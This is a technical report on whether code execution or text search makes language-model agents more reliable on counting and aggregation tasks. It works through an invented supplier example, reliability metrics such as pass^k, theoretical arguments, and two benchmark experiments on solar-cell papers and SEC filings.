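# Code Execution Versus Text Search: Which Makes Language-Model Agents More Reliable on Structured Tasks?

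## Search tools, computation tools and how reliability is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it answers. Some of the tasks people give agents involve counting, ranking, totalling or comparing records such as invoices, log entries or deliveries. For these tasks, an agent can either search for text that looks relevant, read it and work out the answer itself, or write a short program or database query, have a computer run it and report the output.

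An invented example shows the difference. A company's file, suppliers.csv, lists each supplier, its region and how many late deliveries it made last year.

| supplier | region | late |
|---|---|---|
| Abbot Steel | North | 4 |
| Birch Packaging | South | 1 |
| Corran Glass | North | 2 |
| Dale Textiles | North | 3 |
| Elm Foods | East | 5 |
| Firth Paper | North | 0 |
| Garnet Tools | South | 3 |
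| Hale Plastics | North | 7 |
| Ivory Paints | East | 2 |
| Juniper Timber | North | 3 |

A manager asks an agent how many suppliers in the North region were late more than twice. The right answer is four (Abbot Steel, Dale Textiles, Hale Plastics and Juniper Timber). Corran Glass does not qualify because it was late exactly twice.

This is a structured task, meaning one whose right answer follows from exact operations, such as filtering, counting or sorting, over definite items. It is also an aggregation question, because the answer depends on many records. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits such a question into a type of thing and a set of conditions, each either true or false of any given thing. Here the type is "supplier" and the conditions are "region is North" and "late is greater than 2". The count is the number of suppliers that meet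 both conditions, so missing even one makes it wrong.

### The same question through three tools

Suppose first that the agent has a passage search tool, which returns the k passages that best match a query. Each row of the file is one passage, and k is 3. The tool scores all ten rows against the question and returns, say, Hale Plastics, Abbot Steel and Elm Foods. The model receives only those three rows. It discards Elm Foods, which is in the East, counts the other two itself and answers "two", which is correct for the rows it received.

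Setting k to 10 would fix this example but not a file of 10,000 suppliers, because a fixed k suits questions that a few passages can answer. The search service in OpenAI's *Retrieval* documentation returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. It splits files into chunks of up to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the example's whole supplier table would fit in one chunk.

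Now give the agent grep, a standard command that prints every line of a file matching a pattern. The agent runs `grep "North" suppliers.csv`, and the model sees six lines:

```
Abbot Steel,North,4
Corran Glass,North,2
Dale Textiles,North,3
Firth Paper,North,0
Hale Plastics,North,7
Juniper Timber,North,3
```

The machine has picked out the entire region, but the model still has to compare six numbers with two and count the ones that pass. If it makes no mistakes, it answers "four".

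With a database, the agent can write a query in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM suppliers
WHERE region = 'North' AND late > 2;
```

The database applies both conditions, counts the matching rows and returns only the number 4 to the model. A three-line Python program over the file would do the same. The model has to turn the manager's words into a query, which includes reading "more than twice" as `> 2` and not `>= 2`. It also needs the name of the `late` column and the format of the region column, which contains the word "North" and not a code such as "N". *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) supplies this kind of information by giving the model the list of columns and summary statistics for each one before it writes the query.

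### Names for the tools and the software around them

A search tool returns passages or lines of text that match a query, and the model then has to read them and do any calculations itself. Lexical search matches words or patterns. Grep is the simplest form. BM25, an older but still common ranking formula, scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words and gives more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval, or vector search, matches by meaning. A separate model turns the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and the tool returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

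OpenAI's documentation illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on word overlap with the question but 65% on closeness of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on word overlap and 28% on meaning. Many products combine the two methods, including the tool described in OpenAI's *File search* documentation.

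Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts the top few passages from a search into the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. In its basic form, this happens once, in a fixed order. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent with a search tool instead picks its own search terms, runs as many searches as it sees fit and judges when it has found enough. An agent that received the three rows above could notice that it had seen only three and search again.

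A computation tool, such as a Python interpreter, database or calculator, executes exact instructions that the model writes. In text-to-SQL, the model translates a question into a database query, which the database then runs, as in the third version of the supplier example. This requires an existing database. Koshorek and colleagues start from ordinary documents, so they first have a model read each document and fill in one row of a table.

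A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can run programs and shell commands over files, including search commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and checking results, in which the agent may search files, edit them and run tests many times.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its tool calls and controls what it sees. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The fourth condition would exclude some bare experimental set-ups that researchers call harnesses, so the looser definition is more useful for reading their experiments.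 "Evaluation harness" is an unrelated term for the software that runs a set of test tasks and grades the results.

Harness settings can change an answer even when the model and the tool stay the same. If a harness cuts tool output off after five lines, the output of the grep search above omits Juniper Timber, and a model that reads the remaining lines perfectly will answer "three". A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

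### The boundary between searching and computing

The definitions above put grep among the search tools, but an agent usually runs grep as a command, and the command can do more than print lines. With the option `-c`, described in GNU's *General Output Control* (GNU is the free-software project behind the most common version of grep), it prints the number of matching lines instead. `grep -c "North" suppliers.csv` prints 6, which is an exact count of the wrong thing. A longer pattern gets the whole way:

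```
grep -cE ',North,([3-9]|[1-9][0-9]+)$' suppliers.csv
```

This counts the lines that end in "North" followed by a number of three or more, and it prints 4. It does everything that the SQL query did. An agent doesn't need a full command line for this. The built-in search tool described in Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code can return file names, matching lines or a count of matches with a total. Sen and colleagues say that once a model can write its own grep commands, the distinction between a retrieval strategy and an agent's general capability becomes less clear.

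Code execution also overlaps with search because programs often begin by searching. A Python script that opens suppliers.csv and keeps the lines containing "North" does lexical search. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documentation describes a feature in which the model writes a program that calls other tools, including search and database tools. In its example, the model checks whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. If the model calls the lookup tool directly, it makes 20 separate calls, and thousands of expense lines pass through its context. If it instead writes a script, the script makes the same lookups, compares the totals with the limits and returns only the names of those who overspent.

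A useful way to compare the tools is therefore by how they divide the work between the machine and the model. The work has two steps: selecting the relevant records, and then comparing, adding, sorting or counting them. In passage search, the machine narrows the field by similarity, and the model does the exact selection and all of the computation. With a plain grep for "North", the machine does half of the selection. With the SQL query or the long grep pattern, the machine does both steps, and the model only specifies them.

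An experimenter may label one condition "search" and another "code" even though agents in the "search" condition can run `grep -c`, which counts matching lines. To interpret the results, readers need to know which operations each condition allowed and what output reached the model. Koshorek and colleagues gave the passage-search systems a model with stronger reasoning than the one in their own system, on the grounds that their system did its reasoning in SQL while the others relied on the model for it.

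### Average accuracy and consistency

In this report, reliability covers how often an agent is right on average, how consistently it gets the same task right across repeated runs, and what kinds of errors it makes. Average accuracy, the simplest of the three, is the share of runs that end in the right answer when every task is run one or more times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this figure hides too much, because it does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

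Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent can write a correct query in one run and a faulty one in the next. To measure this consistency, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. Pass^k is the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is easily confused with the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k falls or stays level as k grows, whereas pass@k rises or stays level.

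Two agents with the same average accuracy of 80% can have different pass^3 scores, where pass^3 is the chance that three runs of the same task all succeed. If agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task and its runs are independent, its pass^3 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^3 is 80%.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
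|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 51% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 99% | 80% |
| pass^3 divided by average accuracy | 0.64 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The last two rows are attempts to isolate consistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on it, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

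Which agent is better depends on the use. Users can learn which tasks not to give agent B, but they can't do this with agent A. However, if agent A runs three times on each task, at least two runs will be right in about 90% of cases, so taking a majority vote would raise its accuracy by about ten points, while agent B's accuracy would stay the same.

These measures partly reflect accuracy. If a new tool raises agent A's accuracy from 80% to 90% on every task, the agent's pass^3 rises from 51% to 73%. The ten-point gain in accuracy alone produces this 22-point gain. A large rise in pass^k is therefore weak evidence that a tool has made an agent steadier in any other way, unless the rise exceeds what the change in accuracy would produce by itself.

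Raising the average accuracy to the power k gives pass^k without repeated runs when every task has the same success rate and the runs are independent. Anthropic illustrates pass^k this way, with a 75% success rate giving about 42% for three runs, but notes that rates differ, perhaps 90% on one task and 50% on another. For that pair, the average is 70% and its cube is 34%, but the true pass^3 is the average of 73% and 12.5%, about 43%. The same error is most extreme for Agent B. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that real runs are often not independent, and then this calculation can fail even for a single task. As a precaution, *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts every run from a fresh copy of the database, so that one run cannot affect the next.

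The sounder method is to run each task n times, count the c successes and use the formula that Yao and colleagues give:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.4. Pass^k is the average of these fractions over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that this average can conceal changes on individual tasks, so it compares the same tasks before and after a change. Pass^k might stay the same if an agent became more reliable on ten tasks and less reliable on ten others.

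Repeating an identical question tests only the model's randomness, but users also phrase things differently, and files change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists paraphrases, formatting changes, tool failures and changes to a database's layout among the variations an agent should handle. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to a variation by dividing accuracy with it by accuracy without it, capping the result at 1. In the supplier example, the manager might ask for suppliers with "three or more" late deliveries, or a colleague might rename the `late` column. If the column is renamed, an agent that reuses its old query will get an error from the database, while an agent that reads the rows may be unaffected.

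### The kind of error

An agent can give consistent answers that are wrong. If a passage search returns the same three suppliers every time, the model may wrongly answer "two" every time. The agent would then score a perfect 1 for outcome consistency on that question and zero for accuracy.

How the agent words a wrong answer also matters to the manager. "Two suppliers were late more than twice" is a confident falsehood, a wrong answer stated as fact. "I found two, but I have seen only three records" admits a gap. A refusal, such as "I cannot answer this from the records I have", gives no number. Ordinary accuracy scoring counts all three as failures, though only the first is likely to end up in a report to the board. An agent with a computation tool can still produce confident falsehoods. A misspelt column name usually produces an error message that the agent can see and correct, but a query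 with `>= 2` in place of `> 2` runs without an error and wrongly returns 5.

The simplest way to capture the difference is to report the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers separately. If an agent also states its confidence, finer measures are possible, which Rabanser and colleagues group under predictability. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, for example whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. The Brier score combines the two by squaring the gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An agent that wrongly answers "two" with 95% confidence gets a penalty of 0.90 on that question, while one that gives the same answer with 30% confidence gets 0.09.

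## Why running a program should help, and where the argument stops

With ten suppliers, a careful model could answer the manager's question with almost any tool, as long as it received all ten rows. In theory, running a program becomes more useful as the file grows, because a search that returns a fixed number of passages covers a smaller share of the records, and a model that works through records one at a time eventually makes a mistake.

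### Coverage: how much of the evidence reaches the model

Suppose 200 records bear on a question, and a search returns eight passages with one record in each. The model then receives at most 8 of the 200 records, or 4% of the evidence. *AtomicRAG* (2026), which proposes storing documents as single facts, proves the general rule. If an answer needs m pieces of evidence, and a search returns k passages with at most c pieces in each, then

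coverage ≤ kc / m

The limit applies no matter how good the ranking is. Increasing k to 50, the maximum that OpenAI's search service allows, raises the limit in this example to only 25%.

The error from retrieving only some of the records depends on the question. An average over a few records can be close to the true value if those records are typical, but a search picks them for similarity, not for being typical. A maximum or minimum depends on a single record, which the search may miss. Koshorek and colleagues give the example of finding the youngest candidate in a collection of CVs, which requires every CV. If the ranking is unrelated to age, retrieving eight of 200 CVs will include the youngest candidate 4% of the time.

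Longer passages raise c, but they also make ranking harder when the relevant facts lie far apart. *AtomicRAG* models a passage's score as the average score of its facts. If one of a passage's 25 facts is relevant, the passage then has 1/25 of the scoring advantage that fact would have alone, so noise more easily pushes the passage down the ranking.

Raising k can also fail to improve answers in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested basic RAG with GPT-4o-mini on counting questions about a set of research papers. When they raised k from 5 to 50, the share of relevant passages retrieved rose only from 4.2% to 7.2%. The average miscount grew from 46% of the true number to 186%, but the median stayed near 50%, which suggests that the extra text led to some very large overcounts.

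An agent can instead split the question across many searches, so that each has to cover only part of the evidence. Collecting 200 records eight at a time takes at least 25 searches, and more if the results overlap. The agent also needs a way to tell when it has found every record.

None of this applies to a plain grep, which prints every matching line unless the harness cuts the output short, or to a model with the whole file in its prompt. Coverage is therefore an argument against fixed-size passage search, but it is not enough to show that computation helps.

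### Compounding: how small errors add up

Now suppose all 200 records reach the model, and it judges each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 200 correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To get all 200 right nine times out of ten, it would need to judge each record correctly about 99.95% of the time. A database adds no error of its own when it counts the same rows, whether there are 200 or 200,000.

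A plain count is right more often than 13% of the time, because a record wrongly included can cancel one wrongly left out. If half of the 200 records qualify, the total is right about 31% of the time. Errors don't cancel in a list of the qualifying records, so the 13% still applies there.

With a more accurate model, errors become likely only on longer lists. At 99.99% accuracy per record, the chance of a perfect run is 98% over 200 records but 37% over 10,000. High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee correct answers on small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the smallest problems that models get wrong without tools. When told to answer with only the number, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, but it answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 98.6% on products of numbers up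 to 99, but its first error came when the larger number was 43.

The calculation above assumes a constant error rate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the rate rises as a model's reasoning gets longer, because its attention spreads over more and more of its own earlier text. If the error rate starts at ε and grows by g with each step, their bound on the chance of m steps without an error is

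P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−mε − g·m(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o on puzzles about rearranging a list, researchers fitted a starting error of 2% that grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. The bound on the chance of a flawless run then falls to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with about 34 if the error stayed at 2%. It stays above 95% for about two steps. These numbers apply better to the puzzles than to counting, because each move in a puzzle depends on the one before, whereas a model can judge most rows separately and carry over only the running total. The researchers fitted the rates to the accuracy curve that the formula is meant to explain, so the good fit is not an independent test.

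### What the formal results on tools prove

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer proofs that a model with a code interpreter can do things that the same model cannot do in text. Their first theorem concerns the set of outputs that a model produces with at least some small probability. They consider a problem whose solution contains the output of an ideal hash function, which is a string of m bits that nobody can predict without running the function. A model with the tool gets the string in one call, while a model without it has to guess, with a 1 in 2^m chance of being right, or about one in a million for 20 bits. If the string is long enough, only the model with the tool has the solution in its set.

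A model can count in text, so counting suppliers is unlike guessing a hash, and the second theorem is more relevant. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, the same as a loop that checks ten. Working through the loop in words takes tokens in proportion to the numbers checked. For any token limit, a large enough problem will therefore fit as a program but not as written-out steps. Lin and Xu include the tool's input and output in the token total, so the advantage depends on keeping the data out of the prompt. A program that prints all 10,000 supplier rows for the model to read loses most of that advantage.

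Both theorems are about what a model can do at all, not how often it does it. That makes them closer to pass@k, which needs one success in k runs, than to pass^k, which needs all k runs to succeed. The accompanying experiment also measured whether a model ever succeeded. Lin and Xu gave a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to use Python, and a text-only Qwen3-8B, 256 attempts each at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. On 15.4% of the problems, the Python version succeeded at least once and the text-only model never did, while the reverse happened on 1.8%. The proofs also assume, correctly, that a model with a tool can always behave as if it had none, but they don't show that it will do so when the tool is a hindrance.

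A later theoretical paper, *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026), finds that the gain depends on the tool's memory and interface, not on the model using it. For one family of tasks, a model without a tool needs at least 2^n internal states to handle tasks of size n, while a single fixed model with an unlimited external tape can handle every size. The result applies to recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, and most current language models have a different design.

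### Which tasks favour which tool

The two premises matter more for some questions than for others. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) sorts tasks by how the amount of evidence needed grows with the input. The amount stays constant when the task is to find one phrase in a long text. It grows linearly when nearly every line must be labeled and the labels counted, and quadratically when the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. In the paper's tests, the performance of GPT-5 without tools deteriorated at shorter input lengths on the linear and quadratic tasks than on the constant one.

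The supplier file can supply a question of each class:

| Class | Question | Items to check with 10 suppliers | With 10,000 suppliers | Favoured tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Which region is Hale Plastics in? | 1 record | 1 record | Search |
| Linear | How many suppliers in the North were late more than twice? | 10 records | 10,000 records | Database query or program |
| Quadratic | Which pairs of suppliers in the same region were late equally often? | 45 pairs | 49,995,000 pairs | Database query or program |

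For a constant question, eight passages are plenty, and there is little to compute. A program may even do worse. In OpenAI's example, the sentence about the lunar landing shares no words with the question "When did we go to the moon?", so a program that looks for those words will miss it, while a search by meaning can find it.

Linear questions have both the coverage and compounding problems, and quadratic questions make both much worse. In the ten-row file, the only pair that answers the last question is Dale Textiles and Juniper Timber, and a model could find it by reading. With 200 suppliers there are 19,900 pairs, and at 99% accuracy per pair, the chance of judging them all correctly is practically zero.

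The class describes the obvious method, but sometimes there is a shorter one. For example, a model can count the pairs of suppliers that share a region without checking all 45 pairs. It can count the suppliers in each region (six, two and two) and work out that they form 15, 1 and 1 pairs, or 17 in all. This shortcut turns a quadratic task into a linear one, with or without a tool.

### When external execution wins

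The argument so far assumes that the model writes the right program. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, drop that assumption by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, a trace generator E turns a problem X into a trace Z, which can be reasoning in words or code. In the second, an executor ρ uses the problem and the trace to produce an answer. The risk R(E, ρ) is the probability that this answer differs from the one correct answer.

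The useful comparison keeps the code the same and changes the executor. Either Python runs the code, or the language model reads it and works out in words what it would return. Let C be the event that running the code gives the correct answer. Two more quantities describe the model as an executor:

- e is the chance that the model gets the answer wrong when the code is right.
- r is the chance that the model gets the answer right when the code is wrong or crashes.

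The two risks are then

R(Python) = P(not C)

R(model) = P(C)·e + P(not C)·(1 − r)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the condition for external execution to win:

P(C)·e > P(not C)·r

The left side is the share of all tasks where the code is correct but the model gets the wrong answer, and the right side is the share where the code is wrong but the model still gets the right answer. Suppose the code is correct 90% of the time, and the model gets the wrong answer on 30% of the correct programs and the right answer on 20% of the incorrect ones. The left side is then 27% and the right side is 2%, so the risk of a wrong answer is 10% with Python and 35% with the model. Now suppose the code is correct only 40% of the time, and the model gets the wrong answer on 10% of the correct programs and the right answer on 30% of the incorrect ones. The left side is then 4% and the right side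 is 18%, so running the code is the worse choice. In their tests, which used mostly small or older models, Tong and colleagues measured about 33% on the left and under 2% on the right.

This result is simple arithmetic, and it holds wherever a question has one correct answer and Python runs the same code that the model would otherwise simulate. The advantage of external execution is at most P(C)·e, so it could shrink as models get better at simulating code and e falls.

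Tong and colleagues also argue, under stronger assumptions, that writing the trace as code is no worse than writing it in words. In their model, both kinds of trace contain the same core information, and ordinary language adds only variation in wording that is irrelevant to the answer. Code is then never the worse input for the simple linear predictors they analyse. They acknowledge that this can fail if the code leaves out something that matters to the decision. That risk is mild when the task is sorting numbers but serious when it is reading customer letters. Their framework also assumes that the model has the whole problem from the start, so it leaves out the coverage errors that a search would add.

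### The wrong query, run correctly

Running the code removes execution errors, where the model carries out correct instructions wrongly, but not specification errors, where the instructions don't match the question. In the supplier example, miscounting six rows is an execution error, and writing `>= 2` for "more than twice" is a specification error. Most of P(not C) comes from specification errors.

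An error may come from an ambiguous question, and a database will compute an exact answer to whichever reading it is given. Zhu and colleagues give examples of questions with two reasonable readings and very different totals. "How many high-impact NLP authors?" has the answer 11 if "high-impact" means an h-index (a measure of citations) of at least 50, and 43 if it means the top 1% by citations. A question about stores opened "near HQ recently" has the answer 8 or 47, depending on the distance and the period. Asking the user first would help, and so would naming the kind of ambiguity before rewriting the question. When Zhu and colleagues had models name the ambiguity first, with a second model playing the user, the share of correct rewrites rose from 69% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini and from 45% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. About a quarter to a third of the rewrites were still wrong.

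Studies of mathematical reasoning find the same dependence on the first stage. *TIDE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models with tools, reports that code execution helps with mathematics only when the model first formalises the problem correctly. *From Proof to Program* (2025) suggests that having the tool can even make the first stage worse. With a code interpreter, models made fewer arithmetic and algebraic errors but more errors of logic and more unjustified assumptions, and fewer of their solutions were error-free. GPT-5 graded the solutions, so the exact rates deserve some caution. If the pattern is real, it undermines an unstated assumption of the compounding argument, that the tool takes over the arithmetic without changing the rest of the reasoning.

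A wrong program often runs without an error. About 70% of the failed code runs that Tong and colleagues examined finished normally but returned a wrong answer. The other 30% ended in a syntax error, a crash or a timeout, which an agent could notice and try to fix. Wrong answers made up 56% of the failures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 82% for Codestral, a model specialised in code.

Small flaws in the data have the same effect. If someone typed Hale Plastics' region as "north", a case-sensitive database will leave the company out and return 3 instead of 4. If the figure for late deliveries is missing, the condition `late > 2` drops that supplier without warning. A model reading the rows would probably treat "north" as "North" and might mention the missing figure. r measures this kind of rescue, which is likely to be more common in untidy business files than in the algorithm problems that Tong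 and colleagues used.

Errors can also occur when the model passes input to the tool or uses its output. Guo and colleagues gave twelve models an error-free solver, and the models still failed on 6% to 24% of the harder puzzles because they garbled the format, misread the output or copied it wrongly. Smaller models failed more often. Sato points out that a model may also treat a sum as too easy to need the calculator, and then get it wrong.

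### Fields that need judgement

The query `region = 'North' AND late > 2` works because the file has a column for each condition. Suppose the manager instead has 200 customer emails and asks how many are complaints. No exact operation can decide whether "Third time this month I've waited in for your driver" is a complaint. A program can search for words such as "complaint" and "refund", but it will miss this email and count one that says "no complaints at all".

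Zhang and colleagues saw models fall back on this kind of keyword rule when they could run code over a long text but could not call a language model from within that code. In their full system, the program can loop over the text and call a model on each piece. For the emails, the program makes sure a model reads every one and adds up the labels exactly, but each label is still a model's judgement. With 99% accuracy per email, the chance that all 200 labels are right is again 13%.

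The total may also be biased. If only 10 of the 200 emails are complaints, a 1% error rate in both directions means missing 0.1 complaints and wrongly adding 1.9 on average, so the expected count is 11.8. The rarer the category, the less the two kinds of error cancel. Exact addition doesn't correct this bias, and a precise-looking total may hide it.

Documents that contain plain facts raise a milder form of the problem, because a language model must first put the facts into columns, as in the system that Koshorek and colleagues built. They note that the model might record one million as "1,000,000", "1M" or just "1", so they give it a description and sample values for each column, and a program checks each value's type. The check will catch a word in a number column but not a wrong number. If a question is about something that has no column, the system falls back on using SQL to narrow down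 the documents and then applies ordinary RAG to the remaining ones, which brings back the limit on coverage.

Filling in the table in advance has a practical advantage over judging records afresh for each question, because people can inspect the table and correct it. Until they correct a wrong value, every query that uses it will return the same wrong answer each time it runs.

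## Experiments comparing passage search with database queries

In two studies from autumn 2026, one model answered the same questions with passage search and with a database. It did far better with the database on most questions that depend on many records, as expected from the coverage and compounding arguments. But in both studies the database also contained facts missing from much of the searchable text, so running queries explains only part of the improvement.

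### A test on solar-cell research

Perovskite solar cells are an experimental technology covered by tens of thousands of papers. *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses a table of 45,441 measured devices to generate 755 questions and compute their answers. People entered 40,889 of the records from papers published up to 2021, and a language model extracted the rest from papers published between 2022 and 2026.

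All six systems used Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025, with its reasoning mode off. One system had no retrieval. Four received eight passages of about 300 words each, chosen by BM25, by dense retrieval, by a hybrid of the two, or by the hybrid plus a reranker (a second model that reorders the results). The sixth received the hybrid's eight passages and could also run up to three SQL queries on the device table, using a list of the table's columns and a dictionary that matched chemical names to the table's spellings. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding database queries to passage search, but doesn't test database queries alone.

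The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for papers up to 2021 and then for newer ones.

| Question type | Questions | No retrieval | BM25 | Dense | Hybrid | Hybrid + reranker | Hybrid + SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup: highest efficiency in a named paper | 200 | 2 / 9 | 44 / 67 | 24 / 41 | 40 / 63 | 16 / 42 | 70 / 80 |
| List: papers at or above a given efficiency | 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 44 |
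| Maximum: highest efficiency for a material, and its paper | 70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 67 / 59 |
| Count: papers that report a material | 80 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 42 |
| Median: middle value for a class of device | 120 | 3 / 12 | 17 / 22 | 17 / 18 | 22 / 10 | 20 / 30 | 73 / 77 |
| Comparison: difference between two medians | 100 | 0 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 8 / 6 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 12 | 14 / 10 |
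| Trend: change in a median between periods | 85 | 5 / 13 | 3 / 4 | 16 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 8 / 13 | 5 / 6 |
| All questions | 755 | 1.6 / 6.5 | 16.2 / 22.7 | 11.9 / 15.4 | 16.4 / 19.8 | 9.7 / 18.8 | 51.5 / 50.8 |

Adding SQL raised accuracy by 33 percentage points over hybrid search, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Calculated from the percentages, the gain is 249 more correct answers. Lists, maxima and counts, where every search system scored zero, account for 129 of these, medians for 71, lookups for 47, and comparisons and trends together for two.

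The coverage limit doesn't explain the zeros on list questions, because each list contained between two and six papers and eight passages could have covered them all. But the passages came from fewer than 5% of the papers needed for lists, maxima and counts. Similarity ranking can't apply a condition such as "at or above 20%". *Structure-then-Query* (Lin, 2026) makes the same point with the condition "birth year is before 1985". A vector search finds documents about the right topic whether or not the year fits. Strict marking also contributed to the zeros, because lists and counts had to be exactly right.

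Search works much better for lookups. BM25 and hybrid search put a passage from the named paper among the top eight at least 94% of the time. The reranker made results worse because it moved up passages about record efficiencies in other papers, often pushing out the paper the question named.

### Why comparisons and trends stayed so low

Han and colleagues attribute the failures on trend questions to a missing function. SQLite, the database program in the test, has a built-in function for averages but none for medians. They say that the model used the average instead, and that a few unusually good or bad devices distorted the result.

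At first sight, this conflicts with the 73–77% on median questions, where the same model used the same database. The marking rules may resolve the conflict. A median had to be within 5% of the true value, while a difference between medians had to have the right direction and be within 25% of the true difference. These invented figures show what can happen when a model substitutes averages:

| | True median | Average | Error |
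|---|---|---|---|
| Material A | 18.0% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Material B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 1.2% |
| Difference | 1.5 points | 0.9 points | 40% |

Both averages would pass as answers to median questions, but their difference would fail. The problem gets worse as the true difference shrinks. For a difference of 0.5 points, the smallest that the benchmark allows, the answer must be within 0.125 points, whereas for a median of 18%, an error of 0.9 points is acceptable.

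The explanation could be right, but the scores don't prove it. The model may have found medians for single groups by sorting the values and taking the middle one, and used averages only when it needed two medians at once. Counting the functions in the failed queries would settle this. Either way, using an average in place of a median is a specification error, which a tool with a median function, such as Python, might avoid.

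The trend results also provide too little evidence to rank the systems. The SQL system answered 5 of the 85 questions correctly, the system without retrieval answered 8, and the dense retrieval system answered 10.

### A test on company filings

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three systems each attempted 20 questions three times, for 180 attempts. The questions were of four kinds, with five of each. All three systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness.

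The text-to-SQL system wrote queries for a database of companies, subsidiaries, auditors, insiders (company officers, directors and large shareholders) and the text of annual reports. Vector search retrieved the eight closest matches from 508,714 passages of risk disclosures. The third system, GraphRAG, used a knowledge graph, which stores companies, people and filings as points and their relationships as links. The model wrote a query to find the relevant companies, and a fixed program then retrieved their details and text from their filings.

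| Kind of question | Text-to-SQL | Vector search | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risks of a given type did one company disclose? | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Aggregation, e.g. which audit firm has the most clients? | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| At which companies is a named person an insider, and what are their subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks? | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
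| Does a named subsidiary also file with the SEC itself? | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| All attempts | 36 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

To pass, an answer had to name every required company, include a relevant keyword and avoid certain wrong companies. If a question had a set of correct source filings, the answer also had to cite one of them. The abstract mentions a language model as judge, but in the body Amin describes fixed rules and rejects a model judge because it could hallucinate too. The fixed rules make the scores repeatable but are strict about citations. Ten of text-to-SQL's 24 failures had the right content but no correct citation.

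The database won 15–0 on aggregation, but vector search could not have answered these questions. Its index contained only risk disclosures, and the questions were about auditors, subsidiaries and numbers of filings. Vector search mostly responded sensibly, refusing on 39 of its 60 attempts and never making a statement that the rules marked as false.

Its poor score on single companies is more surprising, because the answer to each of those questions was in text it could search. For a question about Moderna's supply-chain risks, the top eight passages discussed supply-chain risks at other companies, including Nvidia. Its answer to the same question had passed when the collection contained one month of filings instead of twelve. Amin expects filtering passages by company to fix the problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

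The systems also differed in consistency. Each system was tested three times on the same 20 questions, and the outcome (a pass, a falsehood, a missing citation, a refusal or another failure) varied between runs for 7 questions with text-to-SQL, 2 with GraphRAG and none with vector search. The total is 9 of 60 question-system pairs, although one table caption gives 10.

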